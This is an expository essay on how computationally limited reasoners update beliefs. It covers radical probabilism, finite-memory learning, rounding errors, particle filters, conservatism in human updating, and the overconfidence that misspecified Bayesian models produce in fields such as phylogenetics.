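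### Changes of mind that are not updates on evidence

*Radical Probabilism* argues that the freedom logical inductors have is rational in general. Demski takes the position and its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who reached it without considering limits on computation. Jeffrey rejects the view that every rational change of belief starts with learning some proposition, which the reasoner then gives a probability of 1 while leaving every probability conditional on it unchanged. This view amounts to Bayes' rule. Jeffrey asks only that beliefs obey the laws of probability at each moment and that no bookmaker can guarantee the reasoner a loss.

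Defenders of Bayes' rule have a Dutch book argument of their own. Suppose a reasoner gives even odds that the barometer will fall and an 80% probability to rain if it does, but plans to move only to 60% when it sees the barometer fall. A bookmaker sells it a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if it rains, with a full refund if the barometer doesn't fall. The reasoner also bets the bookmaker 10 cents at even odds that the barometer will fall. If it falls, the reasoner sells the ticket back for 60 cents, losing 20 cents, and wins 10 cents on the side bet. If it doesn't fall, the reasoner gets its refund and loses the side bet, so it ends up 10 cents worse off either way.

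Demski replies that this argument works only if the bookmaker knows in advance how the reasoner will react. A bookmaker who could not tell whether belief would move to 60% or to 90% would not know which side of the bets to take. The argument therefore shows that a reasoner who can foresee its own updates should make them by Bayes' rule, at least when it becomes certain of what it observed. It doesn't apply to someone who would have to think carefully before deciding how to respond to a proof. Demski argues that even a machine that knows its own rule perfectly well may be unable to predict its updates, because a limited reasoner may not be able to work out the rule's result before it has done the thinking.

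Jeffrey's best-known departure from Bayes' rule is a small one. It lets a reasoner become, say, 40% sure that it saw someone duck behind a corner, without being certain of any observation. If the probability of E changes to q and the probabilities conditional on E and not-E stay the same, the new belief in H is

q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not-E)

The order of such updates can matter. Demski starts with A and B both at 50% and somewhat correlated, then sets B to 60% and A to 60%. Because raising A also raises B a little, B ends at about 61.5%. In the opposite order, B ends at exactly 60%. The order stops mattering if the reasoner specifies the strength of each update, such as a likelihood ratio of 3 to 2, rather than the resulting belief. Multiplying the odds by two ratios gives the same result in either order.

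The larger departure is to let the conditional probabilities change as well, which bears on trolling. In the earlier example, learning "x implies t" lowered the reasoner's belief in x from 1/2 to 1/3. Such a reasoner might instead study the proof, decide that t is true anyway, and keep x at 1/2. It would then move the probability of 1/4 it gave to "x and not t" to "x and t", whereas Bayes' rule would discard it. If the reasoner did this by a rule that a bookmaker could predict, the bookmaker could profit from the gap between 1/3 and 1/2.

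The philosopher Stephen Yablo argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) that learning that a claim is true can also change one's view of what makes it true, and that conditional probabilities should then be allowed to change. For example, "x implies t" is true if x is false, and also if t is true, so someone who learns it from a proof of t has no reason to doubt x. A defender of Bayes' rule could reply that this person has also learned t and should update on both. That reply is fair when the proof establishes t, but less helpful when the proof only makes t seem more plausible.

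Radical probabilism still limits a series of updates. The certificate argument rules out a reasoner expecting its belief to rise or fall on average. Demski also argues that belief must settle. If it keeps swinging, a bookmaker can bet on x whenever the reasoner's belief is low and charge a fee to cancel the bet when it is high. The reasoner's loss is not quite certain, because its belief might never rise again, leaving the bookmaker with a losing bet. Demski notes that this version of the proof belongs to logical induction, where a reasoner counts as exploitable if someone can win unlimited amounts from it at limited risk.

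The protection works only against bookmakers with limited computing power. A bookmaker who could calculate the reasoner's next prices could buy before every rise and sell before every fall. The reasoner must also be able to tell its own thinking from interference. In Demski's example, a radical probabilist trusts the conclusions it would reach by thinking, but need not trust what it would believe after taking a pill that rearranges its beliefs at random. Demski concedes that people have no precise account of which changes count as a proper continuation of their own thinking. A carefully chosen series of true theorems is hard to classify, because the reasoner does all the thinking but someone else chooses what it thinks about.

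### Bayesian rules for agents that compute

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, the philosopher Josiah Lopez-Wild takes the opposite approach by trying to keep as much of the standard theory as a computer could follow. The theory's two main rules are that beliefs should form a probability function and that learning should follow Bayes' rule. He asks which parts of these a program could satisfy even in principle. He argues that if no program can do something, no real agent can be required to do it, because nobody ought to do what they can't.

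The proposal is meant to settle a dispute between the philosophers Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends idealised standards by arguing that there is no principled way to decide which human limitations excuse a failure. We excuse people for having a small memory, for example, but not for reasoning badly about statistics. Thorstad replies that the relevant limits are those built into an agent's cognitive architecture, and he accepts that what is rational then varies from one agent to another. Lopez-Wild wants a standard that is the same for everyone and possible to meet. He therefore imposes a single limit, computability, and ignores time, memory and noise. He intends his conclusions to apply equally to people, computers and dogs.

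Lopez-Wild's main result is that, on a wide class of spaces, a computable probability function must be countably additive. The reply to Belot in *Bayesian Humility* applies only to Bayesians who drop countable additivity, so if Lopez-Wild is right, no computable agent can use that reply.

His test is less decisive about Bayes' rule. Under it, a computable agent need not know every theorem of PA, since no program can tell the theorems from the anti-theorems. But the test does not rule out requiring the agent to update by Bayes' rule on the theorems it sees, because Garrabrant's trollable reasoner is computable and does exactly that. That an agent can follow the rule does not show that it should. Eisenstat's reasoner is also computable and follows the same rule, yet no troll can make its beliefs swing forever. The two differ in whether the reasoner takes its evidence to be the theorem or the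 fact that someone showed it the theorem, and neither of the two rules determines which to choose.

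## Limited memory and precision: confidence that stops rising or cannot come down

Lopez-Wild's standard sets aside memory, time and noise. Any real reasoner has a finite memory, stores numbers to a limited number of digits and can consider only so many hypotheses at once. These limits more often keep confidence from rising past a certain level, or from coming down once it is high, than make belief more erratic.

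### A memory with five positions

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and a reasoner starts at even odds between the two. For an exact Bayesian, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3. The reasoner only has to remember how many more heads than tails it has seen, but that number can grow without limit, so no finite memory can always hold it.

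Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out the best a reasoner can do when its memory is like a dial with m positions. After each toss, the reasoner moves the dial by a fixed rule that depends only on the current position, the toss and perhaps a random draw. Each position goes with a guess about the coin. With even prior odds, the long-run probability of a wrong guess cannot be less than

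1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

where γ is the largest likelihood ratio a single observation can have, divided by the smallest. For this coin γ is 1.5 divided by 2/3, or 2.25. With five positions the formula gives 1/(1 + 5.06), or 16.5%, however many tosses the reasoner sees. A reasoner that could count every toss would do better than that after 23 of them.

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) explains the proof in terms of how much the dial's position can reveal about the coin. Suppose the dial moves up one position on a head and down one on a tail. In the long run it crosses from position 3 to position 4 as often as it crosses back. It therefore spends 1.5 times as long at 4 as at 3 if the coin is heads-heavy, and two-thirds as long if it is tails-heavy. Being at 4 instead of 3 multiplies the odds for the heads-heavy coin by the ratio of these figures,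 2.25. This is γ, the most that any rule can get from one step. The top of the dial is four steps from the bottom, so the odds at the two ends can differ by a factor of at most 2.25⁴, or about 25.6. If the reasoner treats the two coins alike, the top position justifies odds of 5.06 to 1 for the heads-heavy coin and the bottom position 5.06 to 1 against it. Its belief that the coin is heads-heavy therefore stays between 16.5% and 83.5%.

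The simple up-and-down dial falls well short of this limit. It is wrong 27.5% of the time because it spends so long in the middle positions, where the evidence is weak. Locking the dial when it first reaches an end is worse, with an error of 30.8%. In Hellman and Cover's solution, a toss that points the other way moves the dial off an end position only with a small probability, so the dial spends nearly all its time at the two ends. The error gets closer to 16.5% as this probability shrinks, but never reaches it, because at a probability of zero the dial locks and the error returns to 30.8%.

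Such a reasoner never reaches 99% or 1%, but its belief keeps switching. Suppose the random draw succeeds one time in a hundred. If the coin is heads-heavy, the reasoner will stay 83.5% confident in the right answer for about 2,000 tosses on average, drop to 16.5%, and take about 400 tosses to return, repeating this cycle forever. An exact Bayesian is certain to cross the band from 20% to 80% only finitely many times. Doob's inequality guarantees this, but it applies only to beliefs based on everything the reasoner has learned so far, so it doesn't cover a reasoner that forgets.

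The random draw can save a great deal of memory. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) found problems, for any number of memory positions, on which every rule with that many positions and no randomness does hardly better than guessing, while a two-position rule with randomness is almost always right. But in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, Hellman (1972) showed that for any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, whatever the size of the memory.

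The result also depends on the rule staying the same. Thomas Cover had earlier described a four-position memory that is certain to settle on the right coin, provided that something outside the memory counts the tosses. Each position records both the current guess and whether the current run is unbroken. The reasoner alternates between testing for a run of heads and testing for a run of tails, and the i-th test requires a run of about log₂ i. A heads-heavy coin passes the i-th heads test with a probability of roughly i^−0.74, and a tails-heavy coin with a probability of roughly i^−1.32. The first series adds up to infinity and the second doesn't, so a heads-heavy coin keeps passing heads tests for ever while a tails-heavy coin eventually stops. Berg and colleagues exclude such schemes because a clock that runs for ever needs unlimited memory. That is reasonable for a machine with no outside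 help, but less so for a person who can consult a calendar.

How much the ceiling matters depends on the size of the memory and the strength of the evidence:

| Positions | Highest belief, 60/40 coin | Highest belief, 51/49 coin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.2% | 52.0% |
| 5 | 83.5% | 54.0% |
| 16 (four bits) | 99.8% | 64.6% |
| 256 (one byte) | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

One byte is thus plenty for one question about one coin, but harder questions need much more. Berg and colleagues describe a puzzle with a hidden string of d binary digits. Each report gives a random set of positions and whether they contain an odd or even number of ones. A reasoner that stores about d reports, which takes about d² bits, can find the string by solving them as a set of equations. Ran Raz proved that any method using less than d²/25 bits needs at least 2^(d/25) reports. For a string of 1,000 digits, a reasoner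 with less than 40,000 bits (five kilobytes) of memory needs more than a trillion reports instead of about a thousand. Its belief in the right string may in practice never start to rise, even though the reports contain enough information to identify it.

### How the best forgetful reasoner looks from outside

The economist Andrea Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, asked how a reasoner making the best use of a finite memory would appear to an observer. Her reasoner receives a series of signals, each with a small chance of being the last, and must act when they stop. As that chance shrinks, the best rule approaches Hellman and Cover's: the reasoner moves one memory state per signal in the middle of the range and ignores almost every signal at the ends.

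With the 60/40 coin and five positions, the first head moves the reasoner from 50% to 69.2%. An exact Bayesian would move only to 60% and need two heads to reach 69.2%. The reasoner overreacts because it bases its beliefs on what each position indicates in the long run, and each step up the dial multiplies the odds by 2.25. After a lot of evidence, the reasoner underreacts. Six more heads than tails justify 91.9%, but the dial stops at 83.5%. Wilson connects this with experiments in which people are overconfident after small or weak samples and underconfident after large or strong ones.

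The order of the evidence matters too. Two heads at the start move the dial to the top, and the reasoner may then ignore a long series of tails. Early evidence therefore has too much influence over a short run. Over a very long run, the dial has left the ends many times, so the early tosses no longer affect it and the most recent ones have too much influence.

Two such reasoners can also move apart on the same evidence. Wilson's example uses studies of whether capital punishment deters crime. One person starts at position 2, mildly doubtful, and another at position 4, mildly convinced. They read four studies in the same order: against, for, for, against. The first person moves down to position 1 and stays there. The second moves down to 3, up to 4 and 5, and then ignores the last study. With the 60/40 figures, their beliefs have gone from 30.8% and 69.2% to 16.5% and 83.5%, although the studies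 were evenly balanced. Two studies on each side can come in six orders. Two of those orders move both people closer to opposite extremes, and the other four move one person closer to an extreme and leave the other where they began.

When signals vary in strength, the best rule ignores all except the strongest kind on each side. Only the most telling evidence can then lead to the end positions, which makes them as informative as possible. A reasoner that expects a long wait before its decision can let weaker evidence pass. Wilson proves that the reasoner would not choose to depart from this rule partway through, because no other move would serve it better given its belief at each position. The published version, Wilson (2014), presents the same idea as a game in which a separate player runs each position.

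This is good evidence that an observer cannot infer irrationality from stubbornness alone, but weaker evidence about why people are stubborn. The biases become very unlikely as the number of positions grows, and the theory does not specify how many positions a person has for a given question. Wilson's reasoner also reads every report correctly before failing to act on it, whereas people may misread contrary reports.

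### Rounding to certainty

A computer usually stores a probability in double precision, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, so the largest number below 1 that it can hold is 1 − 2⁻⁵³. Suppose the coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, so that each head doubles the odds that it favors heads. Starting from even odds, the exact posterior after n heads is 1 − 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The nearest number the computer can store is 1 − 2⁻⁵³ after 53 heads and exactly 1 after 54.

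From then on, the program gives the tails-heavy coin a probability of zero, and even a million tails would leave the belief at 1, whereas 54 would bring an exact Bayesian back to even odds. The number of heads needed to reach 1 depends on the order of the program's arithmetic, and some programs stick at the largest number they can store below 1 instead. Shorter number formats round to 1 much sooner. Half precision, which keeps 11 significant binary digits, does so after 12 heads.

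The format can represent numbers far closer to 0 than to 1, so the risk of getting stuck is greater near 1. Its smallest positive number is about 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴. If the same program stored the probability of the tails-heavy coin instead, that number would round to zero only after more than a thousand heads, and the program could still recover after 54. Whether the reasoner gets stuck can therefore depend on which of the two probabilities its programmer chose to store.

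Storing the base-2 log-odds avoids the problem. Each toss moves the total by 1, so 54 heads followed by 54 tails return it to exactly 0. A double-precision number can count this way up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. At that point adding 1 no longer changes the total, so more heads cannot raise the reasoner's confidence, but a tail still lowers it.

Rounding would also let Demski's troll make a reasoner permanently certain of x. If the reasoner stores its belief as a double-precision probability, that probability would round to 1 after 54 theorems that each double the odds of x. Showing it more theorems could not then lower its belief, so the swings would end.

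### Keeping only a few hypotheses

Many problems have too many hypotheses for any program to store a probability for each. A particle filter instead stores a sample of hypotheses, called particles. If 80 of its 100 particles are copies of one hypothesis, the filter gives that hypothesis a probability of 80%. When evidence arrives, the filter weights each particle by how probable the evidence is under its hypothesis. It then resamples, drawing a new set of 100 particles from the old ones at random, in proportion to their weights.

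A choice between two coins, though simple enough to compute exactly, shows how a particle filter can lose a hypothesis. The filter starts with 50 particles for a coin that lands heads two times in three and 50 for a coin that lands heads one time in three. After ten heads, the exact probability of the second coin is 1 in 1,025, so on average only about a tenth of a particle should be left for it. Particles can't be divided, so more than nine times out of ten the filter will have none left for the second coin. If so, ten tails change nothing, because every particle represents the first coin and resampling only copies existing particles. Programming the filter to add new hypotheses occasionally helps only if the right one is among them.

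People face a similar problem when reading sentences. In "the horse raced past the barn fell", most readers take "raced" as the main verb until the last word, and then have to reinterpret the sentence as being about a horse that someone raced past the barn. Payne, Qian and colleagues, in *Particle Filtering with Neural Language Models*, describe how a structure that seems likely early in such "garden path" sentences becomes implausible when later words arrive. A reader who has already dropped the unlikely interpretation cannot shift belief to it, as an exact Bayesian would.

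Levy, Reali and Griffiths (2008), in *Modeling the effects of memory on human online sentence processing*, built a particle filter that processes a sentence word by word and keeps only a limited number of possible structures. It reproduced classic findings about how people understand sentences as they read. It also gave what they call the first rational account of the long-standing puzzle of why the preferred reading of an ambiguous phrase seems to become more attractive over time, even when the new words hardly favour it.

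Resampling can have this effect by chance alone. Suppose a filter has 20 particles, and two of them represent the less likely of two readings. After a word that fits both readings equally well, the less likely reading still has an expected share of 10%, but there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that resampling drops it entirely. Every further neutral word brings another chance of losing it. Eventually all 20 particles will represent the same reading, and because the expected share never changes, that reading will be the initial favourite 90% of the time. Averaged over many runs, the filter's belief in the favourite stays at the correct 90%, but each run ends in certainty even though no word favoured either reading.

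In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, the philosopher Arnon Levy (2023) argues that approximations this crude should not count as Bayesian rationality. His main case is a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall. In the model, people run "only one or a few" mental simulations of the tower, and the modellers estimated that people's performance matched three to seven. Scientists who use sampling to approximate an answer run far more. Critics of the model found that people sometimes think a tower is more likely to fall with its red bricks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all. Defenders replied that people may simulate only part of the scene. This could explain the mistake, but Levy says it does not make the mistake rational.

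His argument about the label is convincing. But swings of belief depend more on whether the reasoner keeps the samples or the model that produced them. Suppose the right belief is 90% and the reasoner draws five samples. There is a 59% chance that all five will agree with the more probable view, in which case its answer will be 100%. A person who judges the tower afresh tomorrow can draw five more samples and get a different answer, but a reasoner that uses the 100% as its prior for the next piece of evidence makes the error permanent.

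### Errors that carry over

Exact Bayesians can use each posterior as the prior for the next update because they lose no information between updates. An approximate posterior carries its error into the next update. A second error may cancel the first, add to it, or keep later evidence from having any effect.

A reasoner that rounds its belief to the nearest 10% after every toss of the 60/40 coin can get stuck at 90%. Four heads take it from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The exact figure is 83.5%, so rounding has added more than six points. Another head would raise its belief to 93.1% and a tail would lower it to 85.7%, but both round to 90%. The reasoner therefore stays far short of certainty, and no number of tails can move it if they arrive one at a time. If it waited for two tails and then updated on both, it would drop to 80%.

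Four heads and four tails should leave the reasoner where it began, whatever their order. But it finishes at 90% if the heads come first, 10% if the tails come first, and 50% if they alternate. Someone who controlled the order could therefore choose the reasoner's final belief, much as Demski's troll can, but could do so only once.

Random rounding would let the reasoner's confidence move again. The reasoner could round 85.7% to 90% with a probability of 57% and to 80% otherwise, which averages 85.7%. Hellman and Cover's best memory also uses chance to avoid getting stuck at the ends. But the same rule would sometimes round 93.1% up to 100%, and no later evidence could then lower it. A reasoner that rounds this way is essentially a particle filter with ten particles.

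Forgetting can also push confidence too high. A reasoner that keeps its posterior but discards the evidence cannot tell whether a report is new, so a second report of the same head doubles its odds again.

Two forgetful reasoners can drive each other to near-certainty from a single coin toss. Suppose Ann sees one head from the coin that doubles the odds, and tells Ben that her odds are 2 to 1. Ben started at even odds, so he moves to 2 to 1 and reports this back. Ann treats his report as independent evidence and moves to 4 to 1. Ben treats her new report the same way and moves to 8 to 1. Ann then moves to 32 to 1, Ben to 256 to 1, and Ann, after six messages in all, to 8,192 to 1. They can still come back, because their odds are finite, but Ann would now need thirteen tails to return to even odds instead of one. They could have prevented this by passing on the original observation and identifying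 which toss it came from.

### Counting evidence at a discount

People often move less than Bayes' rule requires, a pattern psychologists call conservatism. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, explain it as a way to save computation. They assume that changing one's mind has a cost that grows with the size of the change. The reasoner picks the new belief q that minimises

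D(q, exact posterior) + λ × D(q, prior)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ is the cost of computation. The best q is a compromise, proportional to the exact posterior raised to the power 1/(1 + λ) times the prior raised to the power λ/(1 + λ). Since the exact posterior is itself proportional to the likelihood times the prior, the two powers of the prior add up to 1. In odds form,

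new odds = (likelihood ratio)^(1/(1+λ)) × prior odds

The reasoner therefore discounts the evidence but gives its prior full weight. If λ is 1, a head that should double the odds multiplies them by only 1.41, so reaching 1,024 to 1 takes twenty heads instead of ten. The formula doesn't limit how high the odds can go or stop them from coming back down. If λ stays constant, twenty tails would return them to even.

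Zhu and colleagues tested the formula on experiments that Daniel Benjamin collected for a 2019 review. Participants saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags and said how likely each bag was to be the source. Bayes' rule gives the evidence and the prior a weight of 1 each. Pooling the results of eight papers gave weights of 0.47 on the evidence and 0.90 on the prior. Zhu and colleagues then reanalysed 127 observations from four papers in which people updated repeatedly, and found weights of 0.33 and 0.95.

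People also gave the evidence less weight when it was more informative, as the model predicts if each update has a fixed budget. Ten heads shown one at a time should then shift a person's belief further than ten shown at once. In studies of children, the share of answers that agreed with Bayes' rule rose with age. The model reproduces this rise only because Zhu and colleagues set the computational cost to fall steadily from preschoolers to adults, without measuring that cost. These data do not rule out other explanations for conservatism, including misjudging how strong the evidence is and avoiding extreme answers.

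The weight on the prior matters more for large swings than its closeness to 1 suggests. Zhu and colleagues describe people's use of the prior in their own reanalysis as almost unbiased, and the 95% confidence interval for that 0.95, from 0.90 to 1.00, just includes the value of 1 that their model requires. The interval for the 0.90 pooled from the eight papers, from 0.88 to 0.91, excludes 1. A reasoner that keeps only 90% of its log-odds at each step loses more the more confident it is. With a weight of 0.47 on evidence that should double the odds, the loss eventually equals the gain, and belief levels off at about 96% however many heads arrive. Seven tails in a row would then bring it below even odds. With the second pair of weights, the ceiling is about 99% and the fall takes fourteen tails. These figures extrapolate far from averages in short experiments, but they suggest that slightly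 underweighting the prior, which a few draws from a bag would barely reveal, could determine whether a person's confidence keeps growing and how easily it comes back down.

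## When the true hypothesis is not under consideration

A particle filter can lose the true hypothesis by chance, but a reasoner with limited computing power may never have included it, because it can consider only a limited number of hypotheses and must choose them before it knows which will matter. Statisticians call a reasoner misspecified if its hypotheses do not include the true one. This is normal in applied work. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, quotes Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi on whether a researcher might write down the true model in advance: "This could happen, but we have never seen it".

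Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian reasoner's belief concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses as evidence accumulates. If the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, it is the only one in the set. Otherwise, the set may contain several hypotheses, and belief may never settle among them.

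### Two wrong coins

Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner allows only two possibilities, a 1/4 chance of heads or a 3/4 chance, and starts at even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds of the 3/4 hypothesis by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. If S is the surplus of heads over tails, then

log-odds of the 3/4 hypothesis = S × ln 3

Each toss of a fair coin is equally likely to raise or lower S by 1, so the log-odds follow a random walk without drift. After n tosses, S is typically about √n away from zero. After 10,000 tosses, a typical surplus is 100, for example 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails. The odds are then 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1, in favour of one of two equally wrong hypotheses. The probability that S is between −4 and 4, which would keep belief between 1% and 99%, is then only about 4%.

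The winning hypothesis fits the tosses very badly. A coin with a 3/4 chance of heads would give about 7,500 heads, more than 50 standard deviations above the observed 5,050. The other hypothesis fits slightly worse, and the odds measure only this difference in fit.

Chance alone will bring the belief back down. From a surplus of 100, the probability that S falls to −5 before it climbs another L steps is L/(L + 105), by the usual argument for a random walk between two barriers. This is 99% for L = 10,000 and approaches 1 as L grows. The surplus is therefore certain to reach −5 eventually, where belief in the 3/4 hypothesis is 0.4%, and it is also certain to climb back up. The same argument works for any pair of thresholds, so belief crosses every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 infinitely often in both directions.

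The return to even odds can take a very long time. Let m be the expected number of tosses before S falls by one step. The first toss either lowers S by one or raises it by one, and in the second case S must then fall two steps. So m = 1 + ½ × 2m = 1 + m, which no finite number satisfies, and the expected wait for even a single step down is therefore infinite. From a surplus of 100, half of all returns to even odds take fewer than about 22,000 tosses, but one in ten takes more than 630,000. Someone who watched only 100,000 tosses might well conclude that the reasoner had permanently settled on one hypothesis.

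If the coin instead has a 51% chance of heads, the 3/4 hypothesis is closer to the truth than the 1/4 hypothesis, and S rises by 0.02 per toss on average. This expected rise is smaller than the typical random variation in S until about 2,500 tosses, and even after 10,000 there is a 2% chance that the reasoner favours the 1/4 hypothesis. Belief in the 3/4 hypothesis eventually converges to 1, so the swings stop, but the reasoner becomes almost certain that the chance of heads is 75% when it is 51%. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a general version of this result, in which belief concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

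### Why the limits on swings give no protection

In the earlier fair coin example, the reasoner's belief has a better than even chance of crossing between above 99% and below 1% at least six times within 10,000 tosses. Under Davis's bound, an exact Bayesian can give each such crossing a probability of at most 1 in 99, so this reasoner must have put the chance of six crossings at no more than 1 in 940 billion.

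The bound holds under the reasoner's own probabilities, which may not match the coin's. Suppose its belief in the 3/4 hypothesis is 90%. A head would raise it to 96.4% and a tail would lower it to 75%. The reasoner gives heads a probability of 70%, so it expects its belief to stay at 90% on average. But the real coin lands heads only half the time, so the true average is 85.7%. Belief is therefore not a martingale under the real coin. The log-odds are a martingale, but they are unbounded in both directions, so Doob's inequality does not limit them.

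Reasoners about mathematics are in a similar position, since every computable prior conflicts with Peano arithmetic somewhere. The coin example shows that wrong hypotheses can produce endless swings without a troll. It doesn't show that an ordinary search for proofs would produce them, because theorems are not independent of one another as coin tosses are, and an exact tie between two hypotheses is a special case.

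Autzen argues that when two hypotheses are equally wrong, belief in each should approach one half as the coin tosses accumulate, or at least become unlikely to exceed 0.9. Bayes' rule meets neither requirement, even for a reasoner who asks only whether the coin favours heads or tails and considers every bias in each direction equally likely. If the coin is fair, this reasoner's belief that it favours heads ends up equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the reasoner also rules out small biases, so that the chance of heads must be, say, above 60% or below 40%, the belief goes to 0 or to 1, each with probability one half.

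When small biases are allowed, a careful reasoner can tell that its two hypotheses have come to mean almost the same thing, because its estimate of the chance of heads approaches one half. When small biases are excluded, it doesn't get that warning and has to look outside its list of hypotheses, for instance by checking whether a coin of the favoured kind could plausibly have produced the tosses.

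The odds of 10⁴⁷ to 1 are correct given that one of the hypotheses is true, so if none is, one can reasonably blame the user rather than Bayes' rule. But avoiding the error this way requires including the true hypothesis, which a limited reasoner often cannot do.

### Near-certainty about the wrong tree

Biologists have met this problem when using DNA to work out how species are related. The first such Bayesian analysis used 739 DNA positions from five species of great apes and gave its preferred evolutionary tree a probability of 0.9999. Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that biologists often print only the lower ones. Some of this confidence must be misplaced, because the same data can support conflicting trees when researchers change the assumed model of evolution, and switching from DNA to the proteins it encodes can also change the tree.

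Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, trace the problem to comparing wrong models. They start with a fair coin and two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. The probability that belief lies between 1% and 99% is 27% after 1,000 tosses, 9% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. They then replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is less wrong than 0.6 and must win eventually. After 1,000 tosses, the reasoner is still more than 99% sure of 0.6 in 14.8% of cases. The chance of this mistake stays above 1% from 36 tosses to 11,611. The mistake arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. With 0.4 and 0.42, the less wrong hypothesis wins without such reversals.

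For the trees, Yang and Zhu simulated the DNA of four species. A tree for four species has an internal branch that separates them into two pairs, and there are three ways to form the pairs. In one simulation the internal branch had no length, so all four lineages split at a single point and none of the three trees was right. The simulated sites evolved at different rates, but Yang and Zhu analysed the data as though every site evolved at the same rate. In their theory, with enough data, one of the three trees will get a probability near 100%, and each tree is equally likely to be the one that does, which matched the simulation results.

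A second simulation is closer to what biologists face. One tree was true, but its internal branch was very short, with an average of 0.002 changes per site, or about 20 changes over 10,000 sites. The analysis made the same mistake about rates. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 datasets of each length:

| Sites | True tree given less than 1% | A wrong tree given more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 3.8% |
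| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

Going from 1,000 sites to 10,000 made a confident mistake four times as likely.

Simulations can't show how much of the overconfidence in published trees has this cause, and Yang and Zhu suggest only that it may be a major factor. A rival explanation is that sites do not evolve independently, so the data contain less information than the analysis assumes. Dependence between sites should matter most in protein-coding genes, yet the DNA between genes tends to produce more extreme probabilities.

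The same instability appears in real data from other fields. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had received a probability of 0.99. They made 1,000 artificial datasets by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of these, one version received a probability above 0.99, but five different versions did so in at least one dataset. The economists who published the original comparison had continued with the basic version, even though their analysis gave it a probability of 0.01.

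Oelrich and colleagues also worked out that the odds between two regression models vary most from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when both underestimate the noise in the data. So a limited reasoner that chooses a short list of sharply different hypotheses, to cover the widest range of possibilities, is especially prone to false confidence.

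### Counting the evidence at a discount

The simplest fix is to raise the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1, the same discount that Zhu and colleagues used to describe people who save on computation. Statisticians use it because a wrong model can make the evidence in the data look stronger than it is.

For the two coins, each head now multiplies the odds by 3ʷ. With w = 1/2, a surplus of 100 heads still gives odds of about 7 × 10²³ to 1. A power of 0.04 would reduce them to 81 to 1, but after a million tosses a typical surplus is 1,000, which puts the odds back above 10¹⁹ to 1. No fixed power can stop the swings, because the surplus has no limit. The discount also slows a reasoner whose list includes the true hypothesis. If the coin does land heads three times in four, reaching 99% confidence takes about 210 tosses on average with w = 0.04, compared with 10 under the ordinary rule.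 Making the power shrink as the tosses accumulate could permanently prevent near-certainty, but the reasoner could then no longer use its latest posterior as the prior for the next update. It would have to return to its original prior and reweigh all the evidence.

Discounting works better for correcting the stated precision of an estimate. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that when the model is right and data are plentiful, the range to which a Bayesian gives 95% probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. When the model is wrong, the range centres on the least wrong value but generally has the wrong width. Statisticians can choose w to correct the width, though a single power generally cannot correct it for every quantity in the model. Collecting more data usually doesn't correct the width either, though it does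 reduce the influence of a poor prior.

Jewson also describes methods that replace the log-likelihood with a measure of fit less sensitive to outliers, to keep a single extreme observation from dominating the rest. These methods would not remove the swings in the two-coin case, because every toss moves the log-odds by the same amount and so none is an outlier.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) criticises this whole family of methods as "blind to misspecification". It proposes a posterior that adapts when the model is wrong and still gives reasonable predictions. In the coin example, good prediction would favour keeping both hypotheses at 50%, because an equal mixture correctly predicts heads half the time and neither hypothesis does so alone.

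### Averaging over resampled data

Oelrich and colleagues resampled data to expose false confidence, and Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, use resampling to reduce it. They draw M observations at random from the original N, allowing repeats, and compute the posterior as if these were the real data. They do this about 100 times and average the posteriors.

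For the 10,000 tosses with 5,050 heads, a resample of 10,000 has on average 100 more heads than tails, with a standard deviation of about 100, so heads outnumber tails in about 84% of resamples. Nearly every resample produces near-certainty for or against the 3/4 hypothesis, so the average belief in it is also about 84%. Resamples of 1,000 tosses would lower that average to about 62%.

Huggins and Miller prove that, when two wrong models fit equally well, the ordinary posterior of each tends to be close to 0 or 1, with equal probability. When M equals N, the averaged posterior is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If M grows more slowly than N but faster than √N, the averaged posterior approaches one half. Averaging also helps when one model is slightly better. If the better model's expected lead in log-odds is twice the typical random variation, the ordinary posterior overwhelmingly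 favours the worse model in about 1 dataset in 50. The averaged posterior gives the better model less than 10% in about 7 datasets in 100,000.

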